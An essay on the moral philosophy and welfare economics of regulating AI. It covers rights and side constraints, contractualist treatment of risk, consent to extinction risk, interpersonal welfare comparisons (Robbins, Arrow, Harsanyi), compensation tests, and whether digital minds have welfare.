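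To prove this, suppose an official cares about something other than welfare. Then there must be two outcomes that she scores differently even though each person is as well off in one as in the other. If everyone in the lower-scoring outcome gets a sufficiently small extra amount of some good that they all like, that outcome will still score lower. But everyone is now better off in it, so the official prefers the outcome that everyone likes less.

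Suppose an official ranks policies by adding up everyone's welfare, but subtracts 5 from the total if inspectors search private computers without a warrant. Two schemes for monitoring AI development each leave ten people at a welfare of 100, and only one uses warrants. The scheme with warrants scores 1,000 and the one without scores 995. If the scheme without warrants is slightly cheaper to run, and the saving raises each person's welfare by 0.1, its score rises to 996. The official still rejects it because 996 is less than 1,000, even though all ten people would be better off under it.

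The proof assumes continuity, meaning that a tiny increase in the good never makes the score jump. With that assumption, it applies to many ideas about fairness. Kaplow and Shavell mention rewards based on merit, punishments that fit the crime, and Sen's own approach of judging policies by people's capabilities.

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang replied in 2003. According to Kaplow and Shavell, the three accept the theorem for a single society with a given set of preferences, but say it takes further assumptions to rule out different welfare functions for different societies. For example, one country might give extra weight to its poor because it once stole their ancestors' land, while still ranking its own policies only by its citizens' welfare. Kaplow and Shavell agree but think the point is irrelevant, because believers in fairness also want non-welfare facts to affect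 decisions within a society. They seem right, since a defender of privacy wants privacy itself to affect a country's decisions, not just its choice of welfare function.

Another way out is to give up continuity. An official could follow unanimity whenever everyone is better off, and let rights decide only when people's interests conflict. This avoids the theorem, but it can make her choices go in a circle. Suppose she uses total welfare when rights do not settle the matter, and has these options:

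| Option | Welfare of person 1 | Welfare of person 2 | Violates a right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Y | 1 | 1 | No |
| Z | 0.5 | 6 | Yes |

X is better than Y because both people are better off in X. Y is better than Z because the two people's interests conflict and only Z violates a right. But Z is better than X because X and Z both violate a right and Z has the larger total welfare.

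The theorem is a weaker objection to side constraints that people can waive. If all ten people knew that they would gain 0.1 from the scheme without warrants, they could agree to the searches. A conflict remains where the government cannot ask everyone, or where someone refuses a policy that would benefit her. The government of a country of 300 million people can never ask everyone, so a strict constraint will sometimes block a policy that would have helped them all. Nozick's followers would have to accept this in order to let people decide for themselves.

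### Comparing complaints instead of totals

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to compare people's interests without adding them up. Under his view, contractualism, an action is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so the person with the strongest complaint takes priority. In an example that Rüger uses, a rescuer can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Each of the others can complain only about one headache, so the rescuer should save Ann no matter how many of them there are.

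In the release example, each of the ten could complain of losing 10, and each of the ninety could complain of missing a gain of 2. A contractualist who looked only at these amounts would block the release, even if a million people stood to gain 2 each. But Scanlon lets the number of people matter when complaints are equally strong, so a rescuer who can save either one life or two should save two.

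The outcomes in these examples are certain, but new technology mostly brings risks, and contractualists disagree about how strongly a person can complain about a risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, explores the problem with a vaccine example, which Rüger retells. A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines. In the table, a healthy life scores 10, a life with one paralysed leg scores 8 and death scores 0.

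| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Every child lives with one paralysed leg | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die |
| Lowest expected welfare of any child | 8 | 9.99 | 0 |
| Lowest actual welfare afterwards | 8 | 0 (almost certainly) | 0 |
| Expected total, in millions | 8 | 9.99 | 9.99 |

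If complaints are judged after the event ("ex post"), a child who has died under vaccine 2 has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so the government should choose vaccine 1. The government should choose vaccine 2 if complaints are judged before the event ("ex ante"), because each child's complaint against it is then only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Frick favours judging beforehand. If Ann were the only child, anyone who cared about her would choose vaccine 2 for her, and the same is true of each of the million. Whatever happens, the government can tell every family that it did what was best for their child given what it knew. Unlike a utilitarian, Frick can also reject vaccine 3, because a child known to be doomed has a very strong complaint even beforehand.

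Judging complaints after the event may forbid too much. Over enough years, almost any useful activity kills someone, and that person's complaint outweighs each user's convenience. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that principles that truly avoid aggregation would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks, so a government that followed them could hardly allow traffic, let alone AI.

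### Why judging beforehand may permit too much

Rüger argues that Frick's approach brings aggregation back. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 made of heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones. The heavy glass would stop the bullets but splinter, disfiguring the 25 people inside and lowering each person's welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, her complaint is by far the strongest and you should protect her.

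Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected welfare is 25/26 × 10, or 9.62, if the villain shoots at that box, and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's reasoning therefore favours letting one person die to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury, and the only difference is that nobody knows who that person is.

With n heavy boxes, the sacrifice is better for everyone beforehand when 0.5n is more than 10, which means n is above 20. A utilitarian would get the same threshold by adding up the injuries, because when everybody has the same prospects, each person's expected welfare equals the expected average. Whatever is best for each person beforehand then also has the highest expected total. Frick's approach therefore gives little protection against an AI launch that exposes everyone to the same risk and offers everyone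 the same benefits.

When people face different risks, his approach can be even more permissive than adding up welfare. In one of his examples, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future miners. The safety work would save two lives on average, but his approach favors rescuing Jones because no future miner has as strong a claim. Suppose that releasing an AI system early would save one patient from certain death but raise the risk of death for eight billion people by one percentage point. On his approach, the patient has the strongest claim, even though the release would kill 80 million people in expectation.

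Frick accepts that his view goes too far when the company would save Jones at the expense of 1,000 future miners, 20 of whom it expects to die. He thinks contractualists should then also consider the greater loss of life. Rüger finds this too convenient, since it lets contractualists use utilitarian reasoning whenever their own theory has an unwelcome result.

He prefers to judge after the event while allowing for how likely the deaths are. In the case of the 100 miners, he puts the chance that at least two would die for lack of the safety work at about 60%, so rescuing Jones may still be right. A simple version of this idea handles catastrophes poorly. Vaccine 2 is almost certain to kill somebody, whereas a launch with a 1% risk of extinction has a 99% chance of killing nobody. If contractualists discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, the launch is easier to justify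 than the vaccine, although its expected death toll is 80,000 times as high.

When a single event could kill everyone, we therefore seem to have to give some weight to the number of people at risk. The philosopher Tomi Francis defends partial aggregation, a middle position on which many serious harms can outweigh a somewhat more serious one but no number of trivial harms can. Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. On that view, the claim of the patient who needs an early release would not automatically take priority.

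In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by the risk given what people know. The hostage in the weak box is already there, so on a natural reading her complaint keeps its full strength even if nobody can see her. This standard could be demanding for AI. Whether a finished system will act against its users may already depend on how it works inside, and the developer does not know the answer. A regulator would then have to decide without knowing how strong the complaints are.

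Judging risks only beforehand also makes it hard to explain what society owes to victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that on this approach, people harmed by a useful but risky practice have no claim to reasonable compensation, because if the risk was fair to them when others imposed it, bad luck afterwards gives them no new complaint. Yet most people would expect an AI company to pay for injuries its product causes.

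### Consent to the risk from AI

One objection to Bostrom's surgery analogy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. An adult may refuse an operation that would lengthen her life, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if she recovers. By the same reasoning, a developer who exposed people to a risk of death against their will would wrong them, even if Bostrom is right that a launch could raise average life expectancy with that risk as high as 97%.

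One critic restated Bostrom's calculation as a bargain in which a developer kills 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In a model that counts only the life expectancy of existing people, this is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. The critic expected most people to find the bargain horrible, and argued that the gamble is worse because the bargain's survivors could have descendants.

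Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows when a launch raises life expectancy but does not show that the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technological progress continue, even if both score the same on every measure of outcomes. He pointed out that the lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to.

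A believer in side constraints can accept his distinction between killing and letting progress continue, but it does not clearly help a developer. A government that declines to ban AI may be letting progress continue, but a company that builds and launches a dangerous system is doing something to people. The point about inequality is weaker. If everyone dies, nobody is worse off than anybody else, and an egalitarian who counted this in favour of extinction would face Parfit's levelling down objection.

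In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom ignores consent. A reader of Häggström's newsletter replied that a 99% chance of good thousand-year lives for everybody is worth a 1% risk of extinction, and that most decisions in history were made without consent or a vote. The reader agreed that asking people would be nice, but doubted that their answer was as predictable as Häggström thought. The historical claim is true, but it shows only that governments have often ignored consent.

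Actual consent from everyone is unattainable. If one person in a million refused, 8,000 people worldwide would object, so strictly requiring it amounts to a ban. A vote would be more practical, but on most accounts of rights a majority cannot waive a minority's protection, and a vote in one country would not bind people elsewhere. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries.

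Morgan-Knapp, in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, suggests a rule that falls between a majority vote and unanimous consent. Under it, regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if it can be expected to leave nobody worse off. They can help an activity meet this condition by imposing strict safety standards. The rule is based on what people would have reason to agree to, and it protects whoever has the least to gain.

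A rights-based limit on superintelligence could be much stricter than one based on average welfare. In the earlier example, where a launch adds 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk fell from 33% to 11% for someone with only a one-in-four chance of getting the treatments. For someone with no chance of getting them, it is zero. Under such a limit, a developer could not launch at any risk until it had offered that person something. People who believe in rights therefore have a reason to insist on sharing the benefits even if they give no extra weight to the worse off.

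Delay does not raise the same issue of consent. People who die waiting for a cure lose a great deal, but on Nozick's view nobody has a right to have others invent one. Their rights are at stake when the state forbids a willing developer to treat them. Even then, a patient can accept a risk only for herself, not for everyone else whom superintelligence would endanger.

### Rights against the regulator

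To slow AI, a government may have to forbid research or restrict what people do with their own computers, and monitor people to enforce the rules. Defenders of rights want limits on each of these powers.

Research has legal protection in many countries. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though the judges also recognised that code makes machines do things. This suggests that a paper about an AI training method would have more protection than running a dangerous AI system.

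Property rights protect developers less than they may seem to. Nozick wrote that owning a knife lets you leave it where you like, but not in someone else's chest. If a training run could kill people who have not agreed to the risk, stopping it need not violate the developer's rights, and even a minimal state may do so to protect its citizens. It is hard to know how much risk is too much, since every car journey puts strangers in some danger. Nozick saw this problem and did not claim to have fully solved it.

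Nozick argued that a society that bans risky activities may owe compensation to the people it disadvantages. For example, it may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, but since she might never have harmed anyone, it should make up for what she loses, perhaps by paying for taxis. He had in mind activities that people need for a normal life, so his argument would support compensating a patient who loses access to an AI doctor more than a company that loses a chance of huge profits.

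Monitoring AI development may intrude on privacy. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Very few developers worked at that scale. But if the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a rule aimed at that ability would need a threshold about 1,000 times lower after ten years. It would then cover many universities and small firms, and officials might have to inspect each one's work to tell whether it was dangerous.

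A utilitarian would weigh the intrusion of monitoring researchers against the disaster it might prevent. Suppose monitoring costs a million researchers 0.01 units of welfare each, or 10,000 in total, and cuts the chance of a disaster costing 200 million units by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit is 20,000 units, so the utilitarian would approve the monitoring. A defender of privacy can answer that this reasoning would justify almost any intrusion if the imagined disaster were big enough. She might accept reports on how many chips a company runs, but want a judge's approval before officials read its files.

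### Rights as rules that promote welfare

Many welfarists, following John Stuart Mill, think governments should respect rights because doing so makes lives go better in the long run. Officials misjudge consequences and sometimes abuse their powers, so a firm rule can do more good than deciding each case on its merits.

Suppose officials consider overriding a right in 100 cases. Doing so would gain 100 units of welfare in each of 5 cases and lose 20 units in each of the other 95. Officials recognise 80% of the good cases but mistakenly override the right in 30% of the bad ones. They gain 400 units and lose 570, so a rule against ever overriding the right would be better by 170. A welfarist can defend this rule even though she knows it will give the wrong answer in 5 cases.

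On this reply, officials should often refuse to calculate because they judge badly, not because rights matter in themselves. The protection therefore disappears if their judgment improves. If they overrode the right in only 20% of the bad cases, they would lose 380 units, and deciding case by case would be the better policy. Believers in rights also think the reply gives the wrong explanation of why violating a right is wrong. The innocent man whom officials frame to stop a riot can object to what they did to him, not merely to the bad results that framing people tends to have.

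The argument is also weaker for catastrophes than for everyday policy. A rule that is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 is tolerable if each mistake is small. If one of those mistakes were an extinction that a search could have prevented, no number of correct decisions elsewhere would make up for it.

### When rights give way

Few defenders of rights think that rights hold whatever the consequences. Nozick left open whether officials may violate side constraints to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Other philosophers hold that a right yields once the harm from respecting it passes some threshold.

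An American court reasoned much like this in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren stopped publication because wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation, after which the right to publish would be worth nothing. The government dropped the case months later, when a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then ran the article. The court had suspended a basic right because of the threat of catastrophe, even though officials could not keep the information secret.

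Defenders of rights who accept the threshold view concede a good deal to welfarists. If preventing a million deaths can justify a violation that preventing a thousand cannot, then harms to different people add up, at least when they are large. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has pointed out an odd result near the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger, one more person wandering into danger makes it permissible to violate someone's right. Welfarists who accept the view also concede something, because below the threshold they can no longer justify a violation by pointing to greater total welfare.

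Risk makes it harder to apply a threshold above which rights yield to welfare. Suppose the threshold is a million deaths prevented. A 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths, enough to permit very intrusive monitoring. A 0.01% chance means 800,000, which is too few unless the threshold applies to the size of the possible disaster instead of expected deaths. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

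Developers could appeal to the same exception. If preventing a million deaths justifies overriding a company's rights, they may ask why preventing 62 million deaths a year does not justify overriding the rights of people who refuse the risk. But an early launch could itself cause the larger disaster. Even if it saved all 62 million people who would otherwise die in a year, it would kill more people than that in expectation if it raised the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

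## Whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's

Nearly every calculation so far, including the threshold at which a right gives way, puts different people's welfare on one scale. The utilitarian verdict on the AI release that would help ninety people and ruin ten depends on that scale. The ninety gain 180 units in total and the ten lose 100. If the ten feel everything more intensely than these figures assume, an accurate analyst would multiply their welfare by some number k. Their loss is then 100k, and a utilitarian blocks the release if k is above 1.8.

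The ten people's choices would not reveal k. They prefer the release blocked whether k is 1 or 10, and they would accept the same gambles in either case, because multiplying all of a person's welfare levels by the same positive number never changes which gamble has the higher expected welfare for her. Maximin also depends on k, but in the opposite direction. Its supporters would block the release on the original figures but allow it if k were above 6, since blocking would then leave the ninety at 36, lower than anybody would be after the release.

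### Robbins's objection

Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no evidence could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Most English economists then accepted that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction if production stays the same, because extra money does less for a person the richer he is. Robbins replied that this premise is about what extra money does for one person as he gets richer, whereas the conclusion compares what money does for two different people.

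Robbins argued that if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A buys. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, because A and B may each claim to get more. A blood test would not settle the question either, because it would measure their blood and not their satisfaction. Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. He thought we could not refute this claim, even if we found it hateful.

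Robbins did not want governments to act on the caste member's view. He believed that modern societies are unstable if they reject the assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, and he was happy to make that assumption for convenience. He objected to economists presenting it as science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprint of a comment from 1938, he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender, but they proved larger. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay defending such comparisons, most economists came to believe that every mind is closed to every other.

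Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* describes the early replies to Robbins. Edwin Cannan complained that nobody would pay to hear economists who claimed not to know what "better off" means, which may be true but does not show that Robbins was wrong. T. W. Hutchison suggested defining the comparison by how people react to the same stimulus, but a sceptic could accept every measurement of those reactions and still deny that it measured satisfaction. L. M. Fraser gave a better answer, accepting that the comparisons are uncertain but pointing out that all social life involves the same uncertainty.

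Fraser's answer is persuasive because, by Robbins's standard of proof, nobody can show that other people feel pain at all. We believe they do because their bodies are like ours and they pull their hands from fire as we do. The same evidence counts against the caste member, who has to explain why a tenfold difference in feeling does not show in anyone's nerves or behaviour. But we cannot use it to determine whether k is 1.5 or 2, and the verdict on the release changes between those values.

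Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that not knowing who gains more welfare from money can be a reason to divide it equally. Suppose a government has $100 to divide between two people. One person's welfare equals the square root of the money they receive, the other's equals twice the square root, and the government does not know which person is which. An equal split produces a total welfare of 21.2. An 80–20 split produces 22.4 if the larger share goes to the more sensitive person and 17.9 if it goes to the other, an average of 20.1. The equal split is therefore better in expectation, provided the government treats the two possibilities as equally likely.

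### Arrow's theorem

Robbins allowed economists to use each person's ranking of the options. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked what a society could do with rankings alone. He looked for a method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one social ranking, subject to four conditions:

- The method works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
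- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences society adopts whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all four. Majority voting, for example, fails because it can produce a circle. Let three equally large groups rank three policies for an AI system:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
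|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forbid | License | Release |
| 2 | License | Release | Forbid |
| 3 | Release | Forbid | License |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer forbidding the system to licensing it, groups 1 and 2 prefer licensing it to releasing it, and groups 2 and 3 prefer releasing it to forbidding it. So whichever policy the government picks, two-thirds of voters want to replace it with another.

The same rankings, held by groups of any size, illustrate the main idea of the general proof. A set of people is decisive if society adopts every preference they all share. By the second condition, everybody together is decisive. If groups 1 and 2 are decisive together, society prefers licensing to release, because both groups do. If society also ranks forbidding above release, group 1 has won against everyone else on that pair. If it doesn't, it must rank licensing above forbidding, and group 2 has won against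 everyone else on that pair.

The third condition implies that the winning group would still win on that pair if people changed their minds about the remaining option. A similar argument shows that the group also decides every other pair. Any decisive group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and splitting these groups repeatedly leaves a single person, who is a dictator.

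Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not remove the problem. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if these strengths cannot be compared between people. In the release example, a method without such comparisons cannot distinguish ten people who would lose their livelihoods from ten who would be slightly inconvenienced.

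### What each rule needs to know

Sen concluded that Arrow had allowed too little information about people's welfare to be used in social choices. Different social welfare functions need different kinds of comparison between people, and allowing each kind permits some rule that Arrow's theorem excludes.

| Rule | What society must compare between people | Changes to the figures that never affect the ranking |
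|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Nothing | Any change that preserves each person's own ranking |
| Sum | Gains and losses | Adding a different constant to each person's levels |
| Maximin and leximin | Levels | Any change that preserves the order of all levels, across people as well as outcomes |
| Exponential priority | Levels and gains, in units of a fixed size | Adding the same constant to everyone's levels |
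| Square-root priority | Levels and gains, measured from a shared zero | Multiplying everyone's levels by the same positive number |

Suppose an analyst has underestimated the ten losers' welfare levels by 31, and each actually falls from 47 to 37 rather than from 16 to 6. The sum still rises by 80, but the lowest level in society now rises from 36 to 37, so a supporter of maximin switches from blocking the release to allowing it. A utilitarian therefore doesn't need to know how well off anyone is, as long as she knows how much each person would gain or lose.

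Prioritarians need to know more. Adding 2 to everyone's level changes neither the order of the levels nor the size of any gain, but the square-root prioritarian switches from narrowly blocking the release to narrowly allowing it. She therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and an estimate of how far above it the ten people are.

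The exponential version, which Blackorby and Bossert describe as the Kolm-Pollak class, avoids the need for a zero. It ranks outcomes by

W = −(e^(−γw₁) + e^(−γw₂) + … + e^(−γw_N))

where γ sets how strongly the rule favours the worse off. But it needs units of a definite size. With γ at 0.02 the release passes, and if the analyst multiplies every figure by 1.5 it fails.

Comparisons of welfare can be useful without being exact. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier writers had concentrated on two extremes, in which welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. One of his examples of partial comparability is the burning of Rome. Someone who cannot say how Nero's welfare compares with that of any other Roman can still deny that Nero's pleasure outweighed everyone else's suffering.

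Suppose each person's true scale could be up to r times larger or smaller than the one the analyst used. In the worst case, every loser's scale is r times too small and every winner's is r times too large, so the analyst has understated losses relative to gains by a factor of r². A verdict based on total welfare is safe if the larger of total gains and total losses is more than r² times the smaller. In the release example the ratio is 1.8, so the verdict is safe only if r is below about 1.34. If r is higher, partial comparability leaves the two outcomes unranked.

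### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi approached the problem in 1955 through choices between gambles. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which means that her choices fit some set of numbers for the outcomes, averaged by probability.
2. Society ranks gambles by expected utility too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is also indifferent.

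It follows that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_Nu_N

possibly plus a constant, where uᵢ is the utility that explains person i's choices and aᵢ is her weight. If society also prefers any gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

The third premise implies that the social value of a gamble depends only on the expected utility it gives each person. Suppose a society consists of Ann and Ben, and social value is 0 when both have a utility of 0, 10 when Ann has 4 and Ben has 0, and 6 when Ann has 0 and Ben has 4. A coin toss between the last two outcomes gives each of them an expected utility of 2. By the second premise, the toss has a social value of 8, the average of 10 and 6. A policy that guarantees each of them a utility of 2 must also have a social value of 8, because both are indifferent between it and the toss.

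The same reasoning applies to any pair of outcomes and any probabilities, so social value must be linear in people's utilities, which means it is a weighted sum of them. In this example, Ann's weight is 2.5 and Ben's is 1.5.

These weights do not show that Ann matters more, because they depend on the scale used for her utilities. If an analyst relabels her utilities to run from 0 to 40 instead of from 0 to 4, all her choices stay the same but her weight drops to 0.25. Her behaviour determines neither the size of her units nor the weight that converts them into social value. In the release example, giving everybody a weight of 1 allows the release, while giving the ten a weight of 2 blocks it, and both sets of weights satisfy every premise. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding people's weighted utilities but does not establish how to compare one person's utility with another's.

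He filled the gap with a separate thought experiment, in which a person judges society as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, notes that John Rawls used a similar device and ended up with a rule that puts the worst off first. Manski regards both as ingenious exercises but doubts that they reveal a consensus. The equal-chance experiment is also circular, because someone who wants to value her chance of being Ben, with his tastes and temperament, must already know how Ben's life compares with Ann's.

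### Diamond's lottery and the Sen-Weymark objection

Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the last place in a trial of a new treatment, which would be worth 10 units to either. If they count equally, giving the place to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Under expected utility theory, society must then regard a coin toss between them as no better than choosing Ann outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

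Governments often treat people equally beforehand and unequally afterwards. Manski's American examples include random tax audits, jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery. These practices show that people tolerate lotteries, though sometimes perhaps because a lottery costs little to run or is hard to corrupt. A welfarist who judges final outcomes has a good reply to Diamond. Once Ben has lost the toss, having had a chance makes his life no better, except through any comfort it gave him, which already belongs in the calculation. Diamond's case still has force for anyone who thinks a fair distribution of chances matters in itself.

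Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the theorem but objected that Harsanyi's uᵢ describes how a person chooses between gambles and need not measure how well her life goes. Suppose all hundred people in the release example are cautious, so that each is indifferent between a certain welfare of 9 and an even chance of 25 or 1. The square root of welfare fits that choice, since √9 and the average of √25 and √1 are both 3. If it fits all their choices, Harsanyi's premises with equal weights lead society to add up square roots of welfare and therefore to block the release.

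That is also the verdict a prioritarian would reach. If the same people had been neutral about risk, the premises would have led to the plain sum of welfare, and society would have allowed the release. Harsanyi's defenders answer that choices between gambles are the best measure of welfare we have, so uᵢ is welfare. That may be a reasonable definition, but it does not follow from the theorem.

### Adding up money instead

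Policy analysts usually avoid these questions by adding up gains and losses in dollars. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks designed their compensation test in 1939 partly to answer Robbins. As Scarantino explains, both had worked with Robbins at the London School of Economics and shared his doubts about comparing satisfactions. A policy passes their test if the winners could compensate the losers, and Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether the winners should do so.

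In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the compensation test can approve both a change and its reversal. For example, it could approve shifting a public AI laboratory's focus from tutoring to home care, and then approve shifting it back.

| | Ann receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring policy | 20 hours of tutoring | 10 hours of care |
| Care policy | 10 hours of tutoring | 20 hours of care |

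Ann and Ben both like variety, and each would happily swap 10 hours of the service they have for 9 hours of the one they lack. If the laboratory switches from tutoring to care, Ben gains 10 hours of care and Ann loses 10 hours of tutoring. Ben could give Ann 9 of those hours of care, which she would prefer to the tutoring she lost, and still be an hour ahead, so the switch passes the compensation test.

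If the laboratory then switches back, Ann gains 10 hours of tutoring and Ben loses 10 hours of care. She could give him 9 hours of tutoring, which he would prefer to the care, and still keep an extra hour, so the reversal also passes the test.

Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails, a rule that gives no answer in this case. Paul Samuelson showed in 1950 that compensation tests can rank policies only in special cases. Ian Little objected more simply that same year that anyone who recommends a policy because the winners could pay the losers has already judged that hypothetical payment is good enough.

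A related problem is that the test favours whatever situation the government starts from when people cannot afford to protect what they have. Suppose each of the ten losers would demand $30,000 to give up their livelihood but could raise only $4,000 to defend it, while each of the ninety winners values the release at $2,000. If the system is not yet on the market, releasing it fails the test because the winners' $180,000 cannot cover the $300,000 that the losers would demand. If the system is already on the market, banning it fails the test because the losers can offer the winners at most $40,000 to have it withdrawn.

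Adding up dollars also gives richer people more influence, because what someone will pay for a benefit is roughly

willingness to pay = welfare from the benefit / welfare from one more dollar

Manski discusses Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael's review of criminal-justice research, in which following this reasoning would mean moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. The reviewers find such results troubling but still recommend the method, along with a separate study of fairness. Manski objects that they never explain how to combine the two.

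Safety rules for AI could have the same effect. Suppose two cities of 100,000 people each have an AI-controlled power grid that exposes every resident to a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death. A backup system costing $50 million a year would remove the risk in one city and prevent 10 expected deaths a year there.

| | Richer city | Poorer city |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 10 | 10 |
| Willingness to pay per resident | $1,200 | $300 |
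| Total benefit | $120 million | $30 million |
| Cost | $50 million | $50 million |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

An official who used the average willingness to pay of $750 in both cities would count $75 million of benefits in each and approve both systems. Approval helps residents of the poorer city if national taxpayers cover most of the cost. If the residents pay for the system themselves, each pays $500 for something she values at $300. Income weights like those in the 2023 Circular A-4 can correct for differences in how much a dollar matters to each person, but whoever chooses the weights makes the comparison between people that the method was supposed to avoid.

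### Choosing a welfare function to fit the conclusion

If evidence cannot determine the weights, an analyst can adjust them until the calculation gives the answer she wants. In 2011 Manski accused some economists of doing this deliberately and presenting advocacy as practical science, and he repeats the charge in his 2025 paper. He names no offenders there, so it is hard to say how common the practice is, but the opportunity exists. Someone who favours the AI release can raise welfare to the power of 0.6 and someone who opposes it can use 0.5, and each can call the choice a moderate concern for the worse off.

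Choices that researchers make in good faith can affect their conclusions just as much. Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus published opposing conclusions about climate policy in 2007. Stern used a low discount rate and recommended fast, deep cuts in emissions, whereas Nordhaus used a higher rate and recommended a slower start. Manski points out that researchers choose such rates themselves. In work on income tax, they also choose how much extra weight to give the worse off, without measuring how much the public cares about inequality.

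Manski would like economists to study what people actually want, including their views on fairness and on how society should combine their preferences. This would make the choice of weights less arbitrary, but it cannot settle that choice. People will disagree about how to combine preferences, and somebody must then decide how to combine their conflicting views, a regress Manski acknowledges. Surveys would also find people who want some groups to fare worse than others, and a welfarist must decide whether satisfying that wish makes anyone's life go better.

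Samuelson thought an economist could legitimately work out the consequences of value judgements she does not share. For the release, this would mean publishing the point where the verdict changes (a power of 0.54 or a k of 1.8) instead of one total. Readers could then see how much the verdict depends on the analyst's choice.

### AI systems that might have welfare

Rough comparisons of welfare between people rely on their similar bodies and behaviour and their shared evolutionary history. An AI system has no nervous system like ours, and it learned to talk about feelings largely from human writing. If any AI system has welfare, we lack most of the usual evidence for comparing its welfare with a person's.

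In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more welfare from each unit of resources than a human does, as Nozick's utility monster would. They describe several ways a digital mind could become one. It might be cheap to run and copy, think much faster than a brain, have more intense or more constant pleasures, or want things that cost little to provide.

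These advantages multiply. Suppose a year of human life costs $20,000, while a digital mind costs $200 a year and lives through ten subjective years in that time, each as good as a human one. The digital mind produces 1,000 times as much welfare per dollar. A utilitarian who accepted these invented figures would move resources from people to digital minds for as long as the difference lasted. Even if she thought there was only a 1% chance that a digital mind felt anything, its expected welfare per dollar would still be ten times a human's.

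Expected welfare becomes unreliable when the comparison is this uncertain. Suppose a government thinks a year of digital life is equally likely to be worth ten human years or a tenth of one. Measured in human years, the digital year has an expected value of 5.05 (half of 10 plus half of 0.1). Measured in digital years, a human year also has an expected value of 5.05. Each kind of life appears to be worth about five times as much as the other, depending on which one the government uses as its unit. To compare them, the government needs a fixed standard for measuring both lives as well as the probabilities.

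Harsanyi's theorem does not establish whether an AI system's welfare should be counted. Its first premise is that individuals choose consistently between gambles, and a well-designed AI agent may do this better than most people. But consistent choice does not show that a system has welfare, and the theorem applies only after society has decided whose welfare to add up. If welfare is defined as the satisfaction of preferences, the total is especially easy to manipulate. A company could build a million copies of a system that strongly prefers the company to pay less tax, and a government that counted every preference would have to include theirs.

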